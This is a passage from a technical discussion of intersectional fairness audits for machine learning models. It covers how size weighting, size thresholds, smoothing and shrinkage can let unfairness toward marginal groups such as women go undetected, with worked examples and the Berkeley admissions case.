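The guarantee can fail when auditors estimate ε from smoothed counts. A subgroup with no approvals makes the ratio infinite, so Foulds and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to every count. A marginal group's smoothed rate is then no longer an average of its subgroups' smoothed rates. Suppose a lender approves no one in ten subgroups of women with two applicants each, and half the applicants in each of ten large subgroups of men. Adding 1 to the approvals and 1 to the refusals gives each female subgroup a rate of 1 in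 4, which is half the men's rate. The same adjustment for all 20 women together gives 1 in 22, an eleventh of the men's rate. The smoothed ε is therefore 0.69 for the full subgroups but 2.4 for sex alone, which the theorem rules out for true rates.

### Distances between score distributions

The result also holds for whole distributions of scores, which Kim and colleagues prefer to compare. At any cutoff, the share of women who score above it is an average of the shares in the subgroups of women. If no subgroup's share differs from the overall share by more than 5 percentage points at any cutoff, the share for women doesn't either. The largest difference over all cutoffs is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

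Kim and colleagues use a broader family, the *integral probability metrics*. Each metric has a set of functions of the score, and the distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their average values for any function in the set. A function's average value among women is again a weighted average of its average values in the subgroups of women, so the proof applies to every function in the set, and therefore to the largest difference. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, belongs to this family.

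### Comparing a group with everyone outside it

The guarantee weakens if the auditor compares each group with everyone outside it instead of with the whole population. Kim and colleagues do this in their subgroup-subset gap, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines subgroup fairness this way. A marginal group's gap can then exceed the tolerance that every full subgroup meets, but it is never more than twice that tolerance.

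Suppose each full subgroup's rate is within t of the rate for everyone else. The overall rate is an average of those two rates, so it lies between them, and the subgroup's rate is also within t of the overall rate. Women and men are each a union of full subgroups, so by the averaging proof, their rates are within t of the overall rate too. But the women's rate may be above the overall rate and the men's below it, so the difference between them can approach 2t.

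The four-subgroup example of Kim and colleagues shows how this happens. One subgroup has a rate of 90%, while everyone else has a rate of 36.7%, a difference of 53.3 points. The marginal group that contains this subgroup also has a rate of 90%, but everyone outside the marginal group has a rate of 10%, so the difference is 80 points, or 1.5 times as large. The subgroup's difference is smaller because the people outside it include another subgroup with a rate of 90%.

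The factor is always less than two, because the gap between a subgroup's rate and the overall rate is 1 − p times the subgroup's difference from everyone else, where p is its share of the population. With q two-valued attributes and subgroups of equal size, the largest possible factor is 2 × (1 − 1/2^q), which is 1.5 for two attributes, 1.75 for three and 1.875 for four. The limit of two also holds for integral probability metrics, by the same steps.

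An auditor who wants the rates for women and men to be within 5 points of each other can allow for this by holding each full subgroup to 2.5 points. The auditor can also compare the subgroups with one another, which doesn't require halving the tolerance. If the highest and lowest subgroup rates are within 5 points of each other, the rates for women and men are too.

### Measures that are not averages

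Some common measures of a model's performance on a group can't be calculated from the same measure on its subgroups. The most important is AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a positive label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative label. The AUC for women depends partly on pairs made up of a Black woman and a white woman. No full subgroup contains such a pair, so the subgroup AUCs don't reflect how the model ranks the two women.

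Suppose a model gives Black women a score of 40 if they will repay a loan and 30 if they won't, and gives everyone else 80 and 70. Within each of the four subgroups defined by race and gender, everyone who will repay scores higher than everyone who won't, so every subgroup has an AUC of 1. The AUC for men as a whole is also 1. Among women, however, the model ranks Black women who will repay (40) below white women who won't (70). If the four combinations of race and repayment are equally common among women, a quarter of the pairs of one woman who will repay and one who won't are in the wrong order, and the AUC for women is 0.75.

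The spread of the scores has the same problem. If everyone in one subgroup scores 40 and everyone in another scores 60, neither subgroup has any spread, but the combined group has a wide spread.

### Comparing women with men within each race

If an auditor compares women with men separately within each race and finds no gap, the model may still treat women and men differently overall. The auditor may mistake this check for a subgroup audit because it uses the rates of all the full subgroups. But it never compares subgroups of different races, and without those comparisons it guarantees nothing about the totals.

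Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans. Of these applicants, 20 women and 80 men belong to one race, and the rest belong to another. The lender approves 80% of applicants of the first race and 20% of applicants of the second, with no difference between the sexes within either race. It therefore approves 32 women (16 of each race) and 68 men (64 of the first race and 4 of the second).

The averaging result still holds here, because the overall rate is 50% and every full subgroup is 30 points away from it. This lender would fail a subgroup audit at any tolerance below 30 points, even though the comparison within each race shows a gap of zero.

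In *Simpson's paradox*, a difference reverses direction when groups are combined. At University X, gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because three-quarters of gender A's applicants belong to race 2, which the university admits less often.

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell published a study of 12,763 applications for fall 1973. Berkeley admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, according to DePaul University's teaching page *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, which also breaks the figures down for six majors.

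| Major | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

(The DePaul page has 835 men in major A, but the other published totals imply 825.)

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six majors and slightly lower rates in the other two. But the six majors combined admitted about 45% of men and 30% of women. About half of the men applied to majors A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* removes the effect of these choices by weighting each major's admission rates for men and women by its total number of applicants of both sexes. The weighted averages are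 39% for men and 43% for women.

One can reasonably argue that comparing applicants within majors is right for Berkeley, if applicants chose freely and departments had good reasons to admit different numbers. That argument is much harder to make for the lender, whose approval rates differ by race. In either case, the result within each category doesn't determine how women fare overall.

Foulds and colleagues got this point wrong. For cases like Berkeley, they define a version of differential fairness that compares groups only within each department. They state as a theorem that if every department is ε-differentially fair, the whole university is too, with the same ε, even when there is a Simpson's reversal. The lender is a counterexample if we treat its two races as departments. Women and men have equal rates within each department, so ε is zero there, but their overall rates of 32% and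 68% give an ε of at least 0.75.

The mistake is in one step of the proof. Each group's overall rate is a sum over departments, and the proof takes the ratio of two such sums. It then divides each department's term in both sums by a rate specific to that department. This generally changes the ratio, unless the rate is the same in every department. The theorem about dropping attributes doesn't use this step and is sound. The later journal version, *Differential Fairness* (2023), discusses the Berkeley study but repeats the faulty theorem and its proof. The faulty theorem becomes true if every group has the same mix of departments, because each group's overall rate is then an average of its department rates, with the same weights for every group.

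## How weighting by group size breaks the guarantee

The averaging proof covers unweighted gaps, but Kearns and colleagues' test multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. When groups merge, their shares add, so this product can grow even if the gap stays the same. That is how the invented lender could pass on every full subgroup but fail on women as a whole at a tolerance of 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues' general result doesn't rule this out, because it applies one measure to every group, whatever its size.

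### Weighted gaps add up

If we keep the sign of each gap, a negative gap means that a group's approval rate is below the overall rate. The size-weighted gap is then the number of approvals the group gains or loses relative to the overall rate, divided by the total number of applicants. At the lender's overall rate of 52%, its 100 Black women applicants would get 52 approvals, but they get 40. The shortfall of 12 approvals is 1.2% of all applicants, so their size-weighted gap is −1.2%.

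| Full subgroup | Applicants | Approvals at the overall rate | Actual approvals | Signed size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 52 | 40 | −1.2 points |
| White women | 400 | 208 | 200 | −0.8 points |
| Black men | 100 | 52 | 60 | +0.8 points |
| White men | 400 | 208 | 220 | +1.2 points |

The shortfall for women is 12 + 8 = 20 approvals, so their size-weighted gap is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2 points. In general, let a marginal group M consist of k full subgroups. Write π_i for subgroup i's share of the whole population and π_M for the share of M. Then

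π_M(r_M − r) = π₁(r₁ − r) + … + π_k(r_k − r)

This is the equation from the averaging proof with both sides multiplied by π_M. If every term on the right is between −d and d, the sum can be as large as k × d. With q two-valued attributes, a first-order marginal group contains 2^(q−1) full subgroups, so its size-weighted gap can reach 2^(q−1) × d.

| Attributes (q) | Full subgroups in a first-order group | Largest size-weighted gap | Largest unweighted gap, if the group is half the population |
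|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2d | 4d |
| 4 | 8 | 8d | 16d |
| 8 | 128 | 128d | 256d |

The same sum applies to false positives, where π_i is the share of people who are both in the subgroup and truly negative. In clustering, the signed gaps add up within each cluster, which gives the same limit.

With enough attributes, the limit on first-order gaps becomes meaningless, because no size-weighted gap can exceed 25 points. If a group has a share p of the population and its rate differs from everyone else's by D, its size-weighted gap is p(1 − p)D. This is largest when the group is half the population, with one half always approved and the other never. At a tolerance of 1 point, the limit with six attributes is 32 points, so it doesn't rule out any first-order gap. If the 64 subgroups are equally large and the overall rate is 50%, the lender can't fail the subgroup audit, because even a subgroup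 it rejects entirely has a size-weighted gap of only 50/64, or about 0.8 points.

A marginal group reaches the limit only if all its subgroups are off by the full tolerance in the same direction. If 128 subgroups were each off by d in random directions, most of the differences would cancel and the total would typically be around 11d. The differences are in the same direction when a model penalises one attribute consistently, for example by lowering every woman's score, so the weighted subgroup test is weakest against this simplest kind of discrimination.

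### Two examples that reach the limit

In the four-subgroup example of Kim and colleagues, the overall rate is 50%, and each subgroup of ten has either 9 positive predictions or 1. Each of the two subgroups with 9 has 4 more than the 5 it would have at the overall rate, so its size-weighted gap is 4/40, or 0.1. The marginal group that contains both has 18, which is 8 more than it would have at that rate, so its size-weighted gap is 0.2, the full 2d that the formula allows for two attributes.

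Kim and colleagues compare the subgroup gap of 0.1 with a marginal disparity of 0.4, which makes the effect look twice as large as it is. The 0.4 is the marginal group's unweighted gap. It is also the sum of the weighted gaps on the two sides of the attribute (0.2 + 0.2), and they use this sum to measure marginal fairness in their experiments. Adding the two sides doubles the result, whereas their subgroup measure takes only the largest gap. Adding the weighted gaps of all four subgroups would also give 0.4.

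The unweighted gap is 0.4 at both levels, so the subgroup audit gives a smaller number only because it multiplies the gap by a quarter instead of a half.

The clustering example of Lee and colleagues is more extreme. There are 256 people, one for each combination of eight two-valued attributes. The algorithm puts the 128 people with the value 0 on the first attribute into one cluster and everyone else into the other. Each cluster has half the population, but each one-person subgroup is entirely in one cluster, so its distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 summed over the two clusters. Multiplying by the subgroup's share of the population gives a gap of only 1/256. The marginal group with the value 0 on the first attribute is also at distance 1, but it is half the population, so its gap is 1/2.

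| | Kim and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 2 | 8 |
| Size-weighted gap of each full subgroup | 0.1 | 1/256 |
| Full subgroups in the marginal group | 2 | 128 |
| Size-weighted gap of the marginal group | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| Unweighted gap at both levels | 0.4 | 1 |

The marginal gap again equals the limit exactly, since 128 × 1/256 = 1/2. With q attributes and one person per subgroup, the same construction gives a subgroup gap of 1/2^q and a marginal gap of 1/2. Adding attributes therefore makes the subgroup gap arbitrarily small, while the separation remains complete.

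Removing the weights would not fix the problem in this example. Any division of the 256 people into two equal clusters has a subgroup gap of 1/256 with the weights and 1 without them, even if it splits every marginal group evenly. A one-person subgroup has the same gap whether or not the algorithm is fair, so all these divisions would get the same score on any measure based on the largest subgroup gap.

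### Why the weight is there

Lee and colleagues defend the weight with a similar case. Suppose one subgroup has a single member and the two clusters are equally large. If the algorithm assigns each person to one cluster, that subgroup's unweighted gap is always 1. Training to reduce the largest unweighted gap could never get it below 1, and reducing the gaps for larger groups would not improve the score. With the weight, the one-person subgroup contributes only 1/n, where n is the number of people.

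Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's size because of sampling error. With this weight, a single tolerance can exempt tiny groups and allow small deviations in the rest. They prove that the weighted gaps in a random sample are close to the true ones for all the groups in the collection at once. The difference shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. It also depends on how complex the collection is, but not on the size of its smallest group.

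Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records and the true approval rate is 50% in every group. The estimated rate has a standard error of 15.8 percentage points for a group of 10 and 2.2 points for a group of 500. Multiplying by each group's share of the records reduces these standard errors to 0.16 and 1.1 points. The small group's weighted estimate is less noisy than the large group's, so weighting by size reduces the small group's gap by much more than its sampling error requires.

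Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, studied how much weighting is necessary. They take the difference between each group's average loss (a measure of prediction error) and the population's, multiply it by the group's weight, and find the largest result over all possible groups. If all groups have equal weight, no method can reliably estimate this maximum from a reasonable amount of data. Estimation is possible if each group's weight is its share of the population raised to a power κ, where 0 < κ ≤ 1. The sample their proof requires for an error of ε grows as 1/ε^(2 + 2/κ), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data when κ = 1 and 64 times as much when κ = ½.

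This argument for weighting is weaker when the list of groups is short. Khani and colleagues' result covers every definable set of people, including sets chosen after seeing which predictions were wrong. If the list is fixed and each group has enough members, an auditor can estimate the unweighted rates directly. Foulds and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, in which the error for each group depends on the number of people sampled from that group.

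### What small groups lose

The main objection to weighting by group size is that it discounts harm to minorities. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with a system that gives the positive outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half the population, its size-weighted gap is 17.5 points. The gap falls to 6.3 points if the minority is a tenth of the population, and to 0.7 points if it is a hundredth. Minority members are treated the same in all three cases, and the ratio measure that Foulds and colleagues propose stays at ln 8, or about 2.08.

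*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fairness standard should at least not be lower for disadvantaged groups, a condition it calls minimal justice. Under size weighting, a model can treat one group c times worse than another and still pass if the first group is c times smaller. At a tolerance of 1 percentage point, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, and right about everyone else, and still pass. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) makes the same criticism about small groups and adds that they are often the disadvantaged ones.

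On real data, the weight can remove protection from groups whose rates an auditor could estimate fairly well. In the version of the Adult census data that Kim and colleagues use, the smallest of the 16 full subgroups has 192 people out of 48,842, enough to estimate a rate to within about 7 points either way. But the subgroup is only 0.4% of the data, so its weighted gap can't reach half a point even if the model rejects every member and accepts everyone else. In their version of Communities and Crime, 1,175 of the 1,180 non-empty subgroups each contain at most 1% of the records, so none of those 1,175 could fail at a tolerance of 1 point.

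Himmelreich and colleagues also point out that weighting by group size can discourage developers from collecting more data on a minority group. Suppose a model is correct for 15% of a minority group and 85% of people overall. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 points. If the developer collects more data on the group until it is 20% of the dataset, and the model's accuracy for each group stays the same, the weighted gap rises to about 11 points. (They give 1.4 points, which is an arithmetic slip.) The developer could then fail the audit only because of the extra data.

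Kearns and colleagues define the weight as the group's share of the underlying population, so an auditor who knows that share can keep using it after collecting extra records. This removes the incentive to avoid collecting data, but a group that really is 1% of the population remains unprotected.

The auditor also can't fix the problem by lowering the tolerance for every group. Holding a group that is 1% of the population to an unweighted gap of 5 points would require a weighted tolerance of 0.05 points. A group that is half the population would then have to be within 0.1 points of the overall rate, which is stricter than most samples could support.

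Foulds and colleagues acknowledge a possible utilitarian defence of the weight. Someone who wants to reduce total unfair treatment might reasonably put large groups first, because an improvement there reaches more people. That aim is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with the purpose of an intersectional audit, which is to find small groups that broad averages hide.

Their experiments suggest that the choice of measure also affects what training achieves. They trained classifiers on the Adult data and scored them using the predicted probabilities.

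| Training objective | Accuracy | Differential fairness (ε) | Size-weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 83.9% | 1.646 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy and the size-weighted gap | 83.5% | 1.334 | 0.026 |
| Accuracy and differential fairness | 81.1% | 0.428 | 0.006 |

An ε of 1.334 allows one subgroup's rate to be 3.8 times another's, compared with 1.5 times for an ε of 0.428. But the third classifier lost more accuracy, so these figures don't compare the two objectives at equal accuracy. The advantage was also smaller when the researchers scored yes-or-no decisions (an ε of 1.602 compared with 1.843).

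### Gentler ways to discount small groups

Weighting by the square root of a group's share is a compromise between full weighting and none. It cancels the effect of group size on sampling error, so in the example with 1,000 records the weighted standard error is 1.6 points for both the group of 10 and the group of 500. Khani and colleagues note that dividing the weighted tolerance by a group's weight gives the largest unweighted gap the group can have. At a weighted tolerance of 2 points, the limits are as follows.

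| Group's share of the population | Weighted by share | Weighted by square root of share | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points | 2.8 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 20 points | 6.3 points | 2 points |
| 1% | no limit | 20 points | 2 points |

Weighting by the square root of a group's share also weakens the guarantee for marginal groups less than weighting by the share itself. If the weight is the share raised to the power κ, and each of k subgroups has a weighted gap of at most d, the weighted gap of the merged group is at most k^κ × d. Setting κ = 0 gives the limit of d from the averaging proof, and κ = 1 gives k × d. With eight attributes, k is 128, so the limit is about 11d for κ = ½ instead of 128d for κ = 1.

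Another option is to combine the subgroup gaps instead of taking the largest. Let S be the sum of the absolute size-weighted gaps of all the full subgroups. The positive and negative gaps balance, so each set has an absolute total of S/2, and no marginal group can have a weighted gap larger than that. In the example of Kim and colleagues, S is 0.4, so the limit is 0.2, which is the true marginal gap. Khani and colleagues prove a similar result: the standard deviation of the subgroup averages is at least as large as the square-root-weighted gap of any group defined by the sensitive attributes, including all the marginal groups.

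These totals restore the guarantee, but chance differences in small subgroups inflate them. In the clustering example, the total is 1 for every equal division of the 256 people, however fair. So a low total is reassuring about women as a whole, but a high total may only mean that the subgroups are tiny.

Recent papers replace the weight with a statistical test. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), the threshold for a violation depends on the subgroup's sample size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns this idea into a score, the *significant excess*. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of a confidence interval for the difference between a group and everyone else. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero.

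Subtracting the margin of error from each gap treats small groups better than weighting by size does, because a large, well-supported gap loses only that margin. But it doesn't protect marginal groups that are missing from the list. Suppose 1,280 women belong to 128 subgroups of 10, and 1,280 men belong to another 128. The lender approves 4 women in each female subgroup and 6 men in each male one. An ordinary 95% interval for any one subgroup extends about 30 points either way, so every subgroup scores zero. The interval for women as a whole extends only about 4 points either side of a 20-point difference, so women would score about 16 points if they were on the list.

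The guarantee still holds if the auditor reverses the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues propose a "pessimist's" test, in which a model passes only if the data show that its accuracy is above some minimum for every group. If its accuracy is above the minimum for every subgroup of women, it is also above it for women as a whole, because the overall accuracy is an average of the subgroup accuracies. But small groups make the test very hard to pass. If a model is right about 9 of the 10 people in a subgroup, the test can confirm only that its accuracy is above about 74%.

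### What a check on pairs of attributes guarantees

Auditors who keep the size weight can bound first-order gaps by checking all the second-order groups. In an audit of sex, race and age band, with two values each, every woman is in one of two second-order groups, Black women of any age or white women of any age. The signed size-weighted gaps for these two groups add up to the size-weighted gap for women. If each is at most d in absolute value, the size-weighted gap for women is at most 2d.

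The limit stays at 2d no matter how many two-valued attributes there are, because a second attribute splits any first-order group into two second-order groups. If race had four values, splitting women by race would give a limit of 4d, but splitting them by a two-valued age band would still give 2d. Checking all third-order groups limits first-order gaps to 4d, and each further order doubles the limit, up to 2^(q−1) × d for the full subgroups.

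In the clustering example, each second-order group that fixes the first attribute has 64 people, all in the same cluster, so its gap is 1/4, half the first-order gap of 1/2. An auditor who checked only pairs of attributes, at any tolerance below 1/4, would have caught the separation, which barely shows up across the 256 full subgroups.

With 18 two-valued attributes, there are 612 second-order groups and 262,144 possible full subgroups. An auditor who wants first-order gaps below d can hold the second-order groups to d/2 or check the 36 first-order groups as well. The 2d limit is more useful to someone reading a finished audit that reports only the largest weighted gap among second-order groups. Doubling that figure gives the largest weighted gap any first-order group could have, even if the auditor never calculated that group's rate.

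## How leaving out small subgroups breaks the guarantee

The averaging proof requires every full subgroup that has members to pass, but many audits use a size threshold that excludes the small ones. Every remaining subgroup can then have an unweighted gap of exactly zero while the model treats women as a whole very differently from men as a whole.

### Why auditors drop small subgroups

A selection rate measured on only a few people can be far from the true rate. If a group's true selection rate is p and the data contain n of its members, the measured rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). At a true rate of 0.5, that is about 0.11 for 20 people and 0.02 for 500. A standard 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 22 percentage points on either side of the estimate for the group of 20, and about 4 points for the group of 500.

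A long list of small groups makes this worse, because the auditor is looking for the largest gap. Suppose a model has a true selection rate of 50% in each of 100 subgroups, and the auditor samples 20 people from each. By chance alone, the observed rate will be at least 25 points away from 50% in about four of the subgroups. An auditor who treated those gaps as real would fail a fair model.

Even fairly large datasets contain very small subgroups once they are split by a few attributes. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 subgroups defined by race, age and gender, eight have fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Herlihy and colleagues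 report that, in practice, analysts tend to exclude such subgroups or merge them into a catch-all category such as "other".

Subgroups have even less data for estimating error rates, because each rate uses only people with a particular true label. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines a model that predicts patient deaths, across 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. Each combination has between 9 and 817 patients, with a median of 45.5. The median number of deaths is only five, so a typical subgroup's true positive rate depends on about five people. The study's main comparison includes only combinations with at least 100 patients and five deaths.

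Dropping a small group from an audit is a reasonable response to noisy estimates, as long as nobody takes the omission to mean that the group passed. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. It adds that an estimate from too little data is not evidence that a disparity is absent.

### What the theorem of Kim and colleagues guarantees

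Kim and colleagues give a formal reason for using a size threshold. Their theorem limits how far the true subgroup-subset fairness gap can exceed the gap measured in the data. (This is the largest difference between any listed group and everyone outside it.) With probability at least 1 − 1/n,

true gap − measured gap ≤ 4R + 2B × √(2 ln(2n|𝒲|) ÷ n_𝒲)

where

- n is the number of people in the data, and |𝒲| is the number of groups on the list;
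- n_𝒲 is the size of the smallest group on the list, or of the smallest set of people outside a listed group, if that is smaller;
- B is the largest absolute value of the functions that compare the scores;
- R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the models and comparison functions together could fit pure noise in a sample of n_𝒲 people. For common classes of model it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_𝒲.

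The proof bounds the chance of a large sampling error in each group, then adds these bounds over the whole list. The chance of a large error falls exponentially as the error grows, so a slightly wider margin is enough to cover many more groups. The number of groups therefore appears only inside a logarithm.

With 10,000 records and a smallest group of 1,000, going from 100 groups to 10,000 raises the last term by only 15%. Adding one group of 10 people would multiply that term by about ten. Lengthening the list therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, but including one tiny group weakens it much more for the whole list. Kim and colleagues recommend keeping a group only if it has at least γn members, where γ is a small share that the auditor chooses.

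The bound is too loose to use as a margin of error. For selection rates, B can be ½, and the last term is then 17 percentage points for a list of 100 groups that each have at least 1,000 members. The ordinary standard error for a group of 1,000 is at most 1.6 points. The bound is larger partly because the theorem gives a stronger guarantee, which holds for every model in the class at once, including one trained on the same data. In practice, the bound is useful for showing what the error depends on.

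The error depends on the number of people in the smallest group, which is a reason to set the threshold as a number of people instead of a share of the dataset. A 1% threshold excludes a group of 9 from a dataset of 1,000, which is sensible. But it also excludes a group of 9,000 from a dataset of a million, though 9,000 people are plenty for measuring a rate. If the auditor collects more data in the same proportions, a fixed number lets more subgroups onto the list, while a fixed share keeps excluding the same ones.

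### What the unchecked subgroups can hide

The theorem covers only groups on the list. To see what an auditor loses by leaving some off, let u be the share of a marginal group M whose members belong to unchecked subgroups. Let p be the overall selection rate, and suppose every checked subgroup in M is within e of p. The rate for M is an average of the rates for its checked and unchecked members, so

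r_M − p = (1 − u)(r_checked − p) + u(r_unchecked − p)

By the averaging proof, the first bracket is between −e and e. Nothing constrains the unchecked rate except that it lies between 0 and 1, so the second bracket can be anywhere from −p to 1 − p. The unweighted gap for M can therefore reach

(1 − u)e + u × (the larger of p and 1 − p)

If u is zero, this limit equals e, as in the averaging proof. If the auditor checks none of M's subgroups, u is 1 and the limit rules out nothing. The table gives the limits when every checked subgroup is within 2 points of the overall rate.

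| Share of M in unchecked subgroups | Largest gap, overall rate 50% | Largest shortfall, overall rate 20% | Largest excess, overall rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 6.8 points | 3.8 points | 9.8 points |
| 25% | 14 points | 6.5 points | 21.5 points |
| 60% | 30.8 points | 12.8 points | 48.8 points |

A group often cannot reach the largest possible excess, because extra selections in one group must be offset by fewer selections elsewhere. If women and men are each half the population and have the same share of unchecked members, neither sex's selection rate can differ from the overall rate by more than the smaller of the two limits, the one on excess and the one on shortfall. With an overall rate of 20% and a quarter of each sex unchecked, that smaller limit is 6.5 percentage points.

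### An audit with no visible gaps

Suppose 500 women and 500 men from 31 ethnic groups apply for a job. One group has 200 women and 200 men, and the other 30 have 10 women and 10 men each. The employer's model selects half the women and half the men from the large group. From each small group, it selects 3 of the 10 women and 7 of the 10 men.

| | Large ethnic group | 30 small ethnic groups combined | All |
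|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |
| Men | 100 of 200 (50%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 310 of 500 (62%) |
| Both sexes | 200 of 400 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The auditor checks every full subgroup with at least 2% of the applicants, a threshold that also appears in audit law. Here that means at least 20 people, so only the women and the men of the large ethnic group qualify. Both subgroups have a selection rate of 50%, so their gaps are zero. An auditor who also checked ethnicity by itself would find no gaps, because all 31 ethnic groups have a rate of 50%. Yet the model selects 38% of women and 62% of men, a ratio of 0.61, which fails the 80% rule.

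Here u is 60% and e is zero, so the formula allows a gap of up to 30 points for each sex. The actual gap is 12 points, because the unchecked subgroups are 20 points from the overall rate instead of 50. A tighter tolerance would not have helped, because the checked gaps are already zero.

Testing the 60 small subgroups one at a time would not have helped either. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* calculates how many rejections a group needs for a test to detect discrimination at the usual 5% level. If the model rejects half the population, a group of 10 needs at least 9. Each subgroup of 10 women has 7, so none of the 30 tests detects discrimination, although the 30 subgroups together leave very little doubt that the model discriminates against women.

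### How sparse real data can be

The Communities and Crime data are real and at least as bad as the example, in which 60% of applicants are in unchecked subgroups. In the version that Kim and colleagues use, 1,175 of the 1,180 non-empty subgroups each have at most 1% of the 1,994 rows, which means at most 19 communities. The average non-empty subgroup has fewer than two communities.

With a threshold just above 1%, the auditor would check five subgroups. The other 1,175 have at least one row each, so together they contain at least 59% of the data. So for each of the 18 attributes, at least one of its two marginal groups has at least 59% of its rows in unchecked subgroups. If the overall rate were 50%, that group could have a gap of 29 points or more even if the five checked subgroups had no gap.

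Kim and colleagues set a much lower threshold for this dataset, 0.1% of the rows, or about two communities, after comparing how well the trained models performed. That may be a good setting for training, but with groups that small the theorem's bound is far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

In their version of the Adult census data, by contrast, only two of the 16 subgroups fall below 1%, and together they contain 425 of the 48,842 people. Even if both belonged to a marginal group that made up a tenth of the data, less than 9% of that group would be unchecked. Leaving out a few rare combinations does little harm to the guarantee. The harm depends on the combined share of people in the omitted subgroups, which audits with size thresholds could easily report for each marginal group.

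### Measuring the whole when the parts are too small

Kim and colleagues reject simply ignoring small subgroups because doing so doesn't ensure marginal fairness, so their recommended list also includes the marginal groups. This works because a marginal group can be large enough to measure even when none of its parts are. In the example, the standard error is about 14 points for a subgroup of 10 women with a true rate of 30%, but 2.6 points for all 300 women in the small subgroups, because the errors in different subgroups mostly cancel. The difference between all women and all men is 24 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side.

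The theorem shows that adding the extra groups weakens the statistical guarantee only slightly. On the Communities and Crime data, adding all 36 first-order marginal groups to a list of five subgroups raises the last term of the bound by about 10%, if none of the 36 is smaller than the smallest of the five.

Once the auditor has the rate for women, they can use subtraction to find the rate for the women whom the threshold left out. The model selected 190 women, of whom 100 were in the large subgroup, so it selected 90 of the remaining 300, or 30%. The auditor needs no extra data for this calculation and doesn't have to assume anything about how similar the small subgroups are.

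A catch-all category can also reveal the unfairness, but only if the auditor draws it within a marginal group. The category "women from all other ethnic groups" has a rate of 30%, which makes the problem obvious, but combining both sexes into "all other ethnic groups" gives a rate of 50% and hides it completely. The merging that Herlihy and colleagues describe could reveal or hide the problem, depending on which attributes the analyst keeps.

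Measuring the marginal group still doesn't protect the subgroups inside it, since gains in some can cancel losses in others. Some marginal groups are also too small to measure reliably. Each small ethnic group in the example has 20 members, so its rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points and is weak evidence of fair treatment.

### Pooling information across subgroups

Instead of dropping a small subgroup, an auditor can estimate its rate partly from other people's data. The basic technique is *shrinkage*, which pulls noisy estimates towards a more stable average. *MESD* (2026), which measures how consistent a model's explanations are across intersectional groups, uses a simple version:

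shrunken estimate = w × (the subgroup's own average) + (1 − w) × (the average for everyone), where w = n ÷ (n + λ)

*MESD* does this separately for each true label. The constant λ controls how strongly the estimates shrink. If λ is 20, a subgroup of 10 gets a third of its estimate from its own data, while a subgroup of 200 gets 91%.

Shrinking small-subgroup estimates towards the overall rate can make the individual estimates more accurate, but it can also hide a marginal gap. In the job example, the overall rate is 50%, and shrinking moves each small subgroup of women from 30% to 43% and each small subgroup of men from 70% to 57%. Averaging the shrunken estimates gives 46% for women and 54% for men, a ratio of 0.85, which passes the 80% rule. The raw counts give a ratio of 0.61, which fails. The averaging proof holds only for true rates, and shrunken estimates all err in the same direction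 when the small subgroups share a disadvantage.

Better methods supplement a subgroup's data mainly with data from people who share some of its attributes. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression to the subgroup rates. In their diabetes data, the regression has a term for each race, age band and gender, one for each of the 32 full subgroups, and some clinical variables. A penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Without the penalty, the regression reproduces the raw subgroup rates, and with a very large penalty, it gives every subgroup the same rate. They choose a penalty between these extremes by testing how well the regression predicts held-out data.

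Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build the same idea into a statistical prior. For an audit of sex and age, they treat a subgroup's true error rate as

a starting value + a shift common to everyone + an effect of sex + an effect of age + an effect specific to the subgroup

and use the data to judge how large each kind of effect tends to be. If the effects of sex are large and the specific effects are small, the estimate for older women depends heavily on the data for other women. The method can also use summary figures from other organisations that have bought the same model. Adding even one such organisation made the estimates more accurate.

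Khodak and colleagues tested the method on subgroups that don't overlap. They note that it could be extended to jointly estimate the rates for all women and for women in their forties, but they leave this out for brevity. An auditor who uses the method as tested still has to measure the marginal groups separately.

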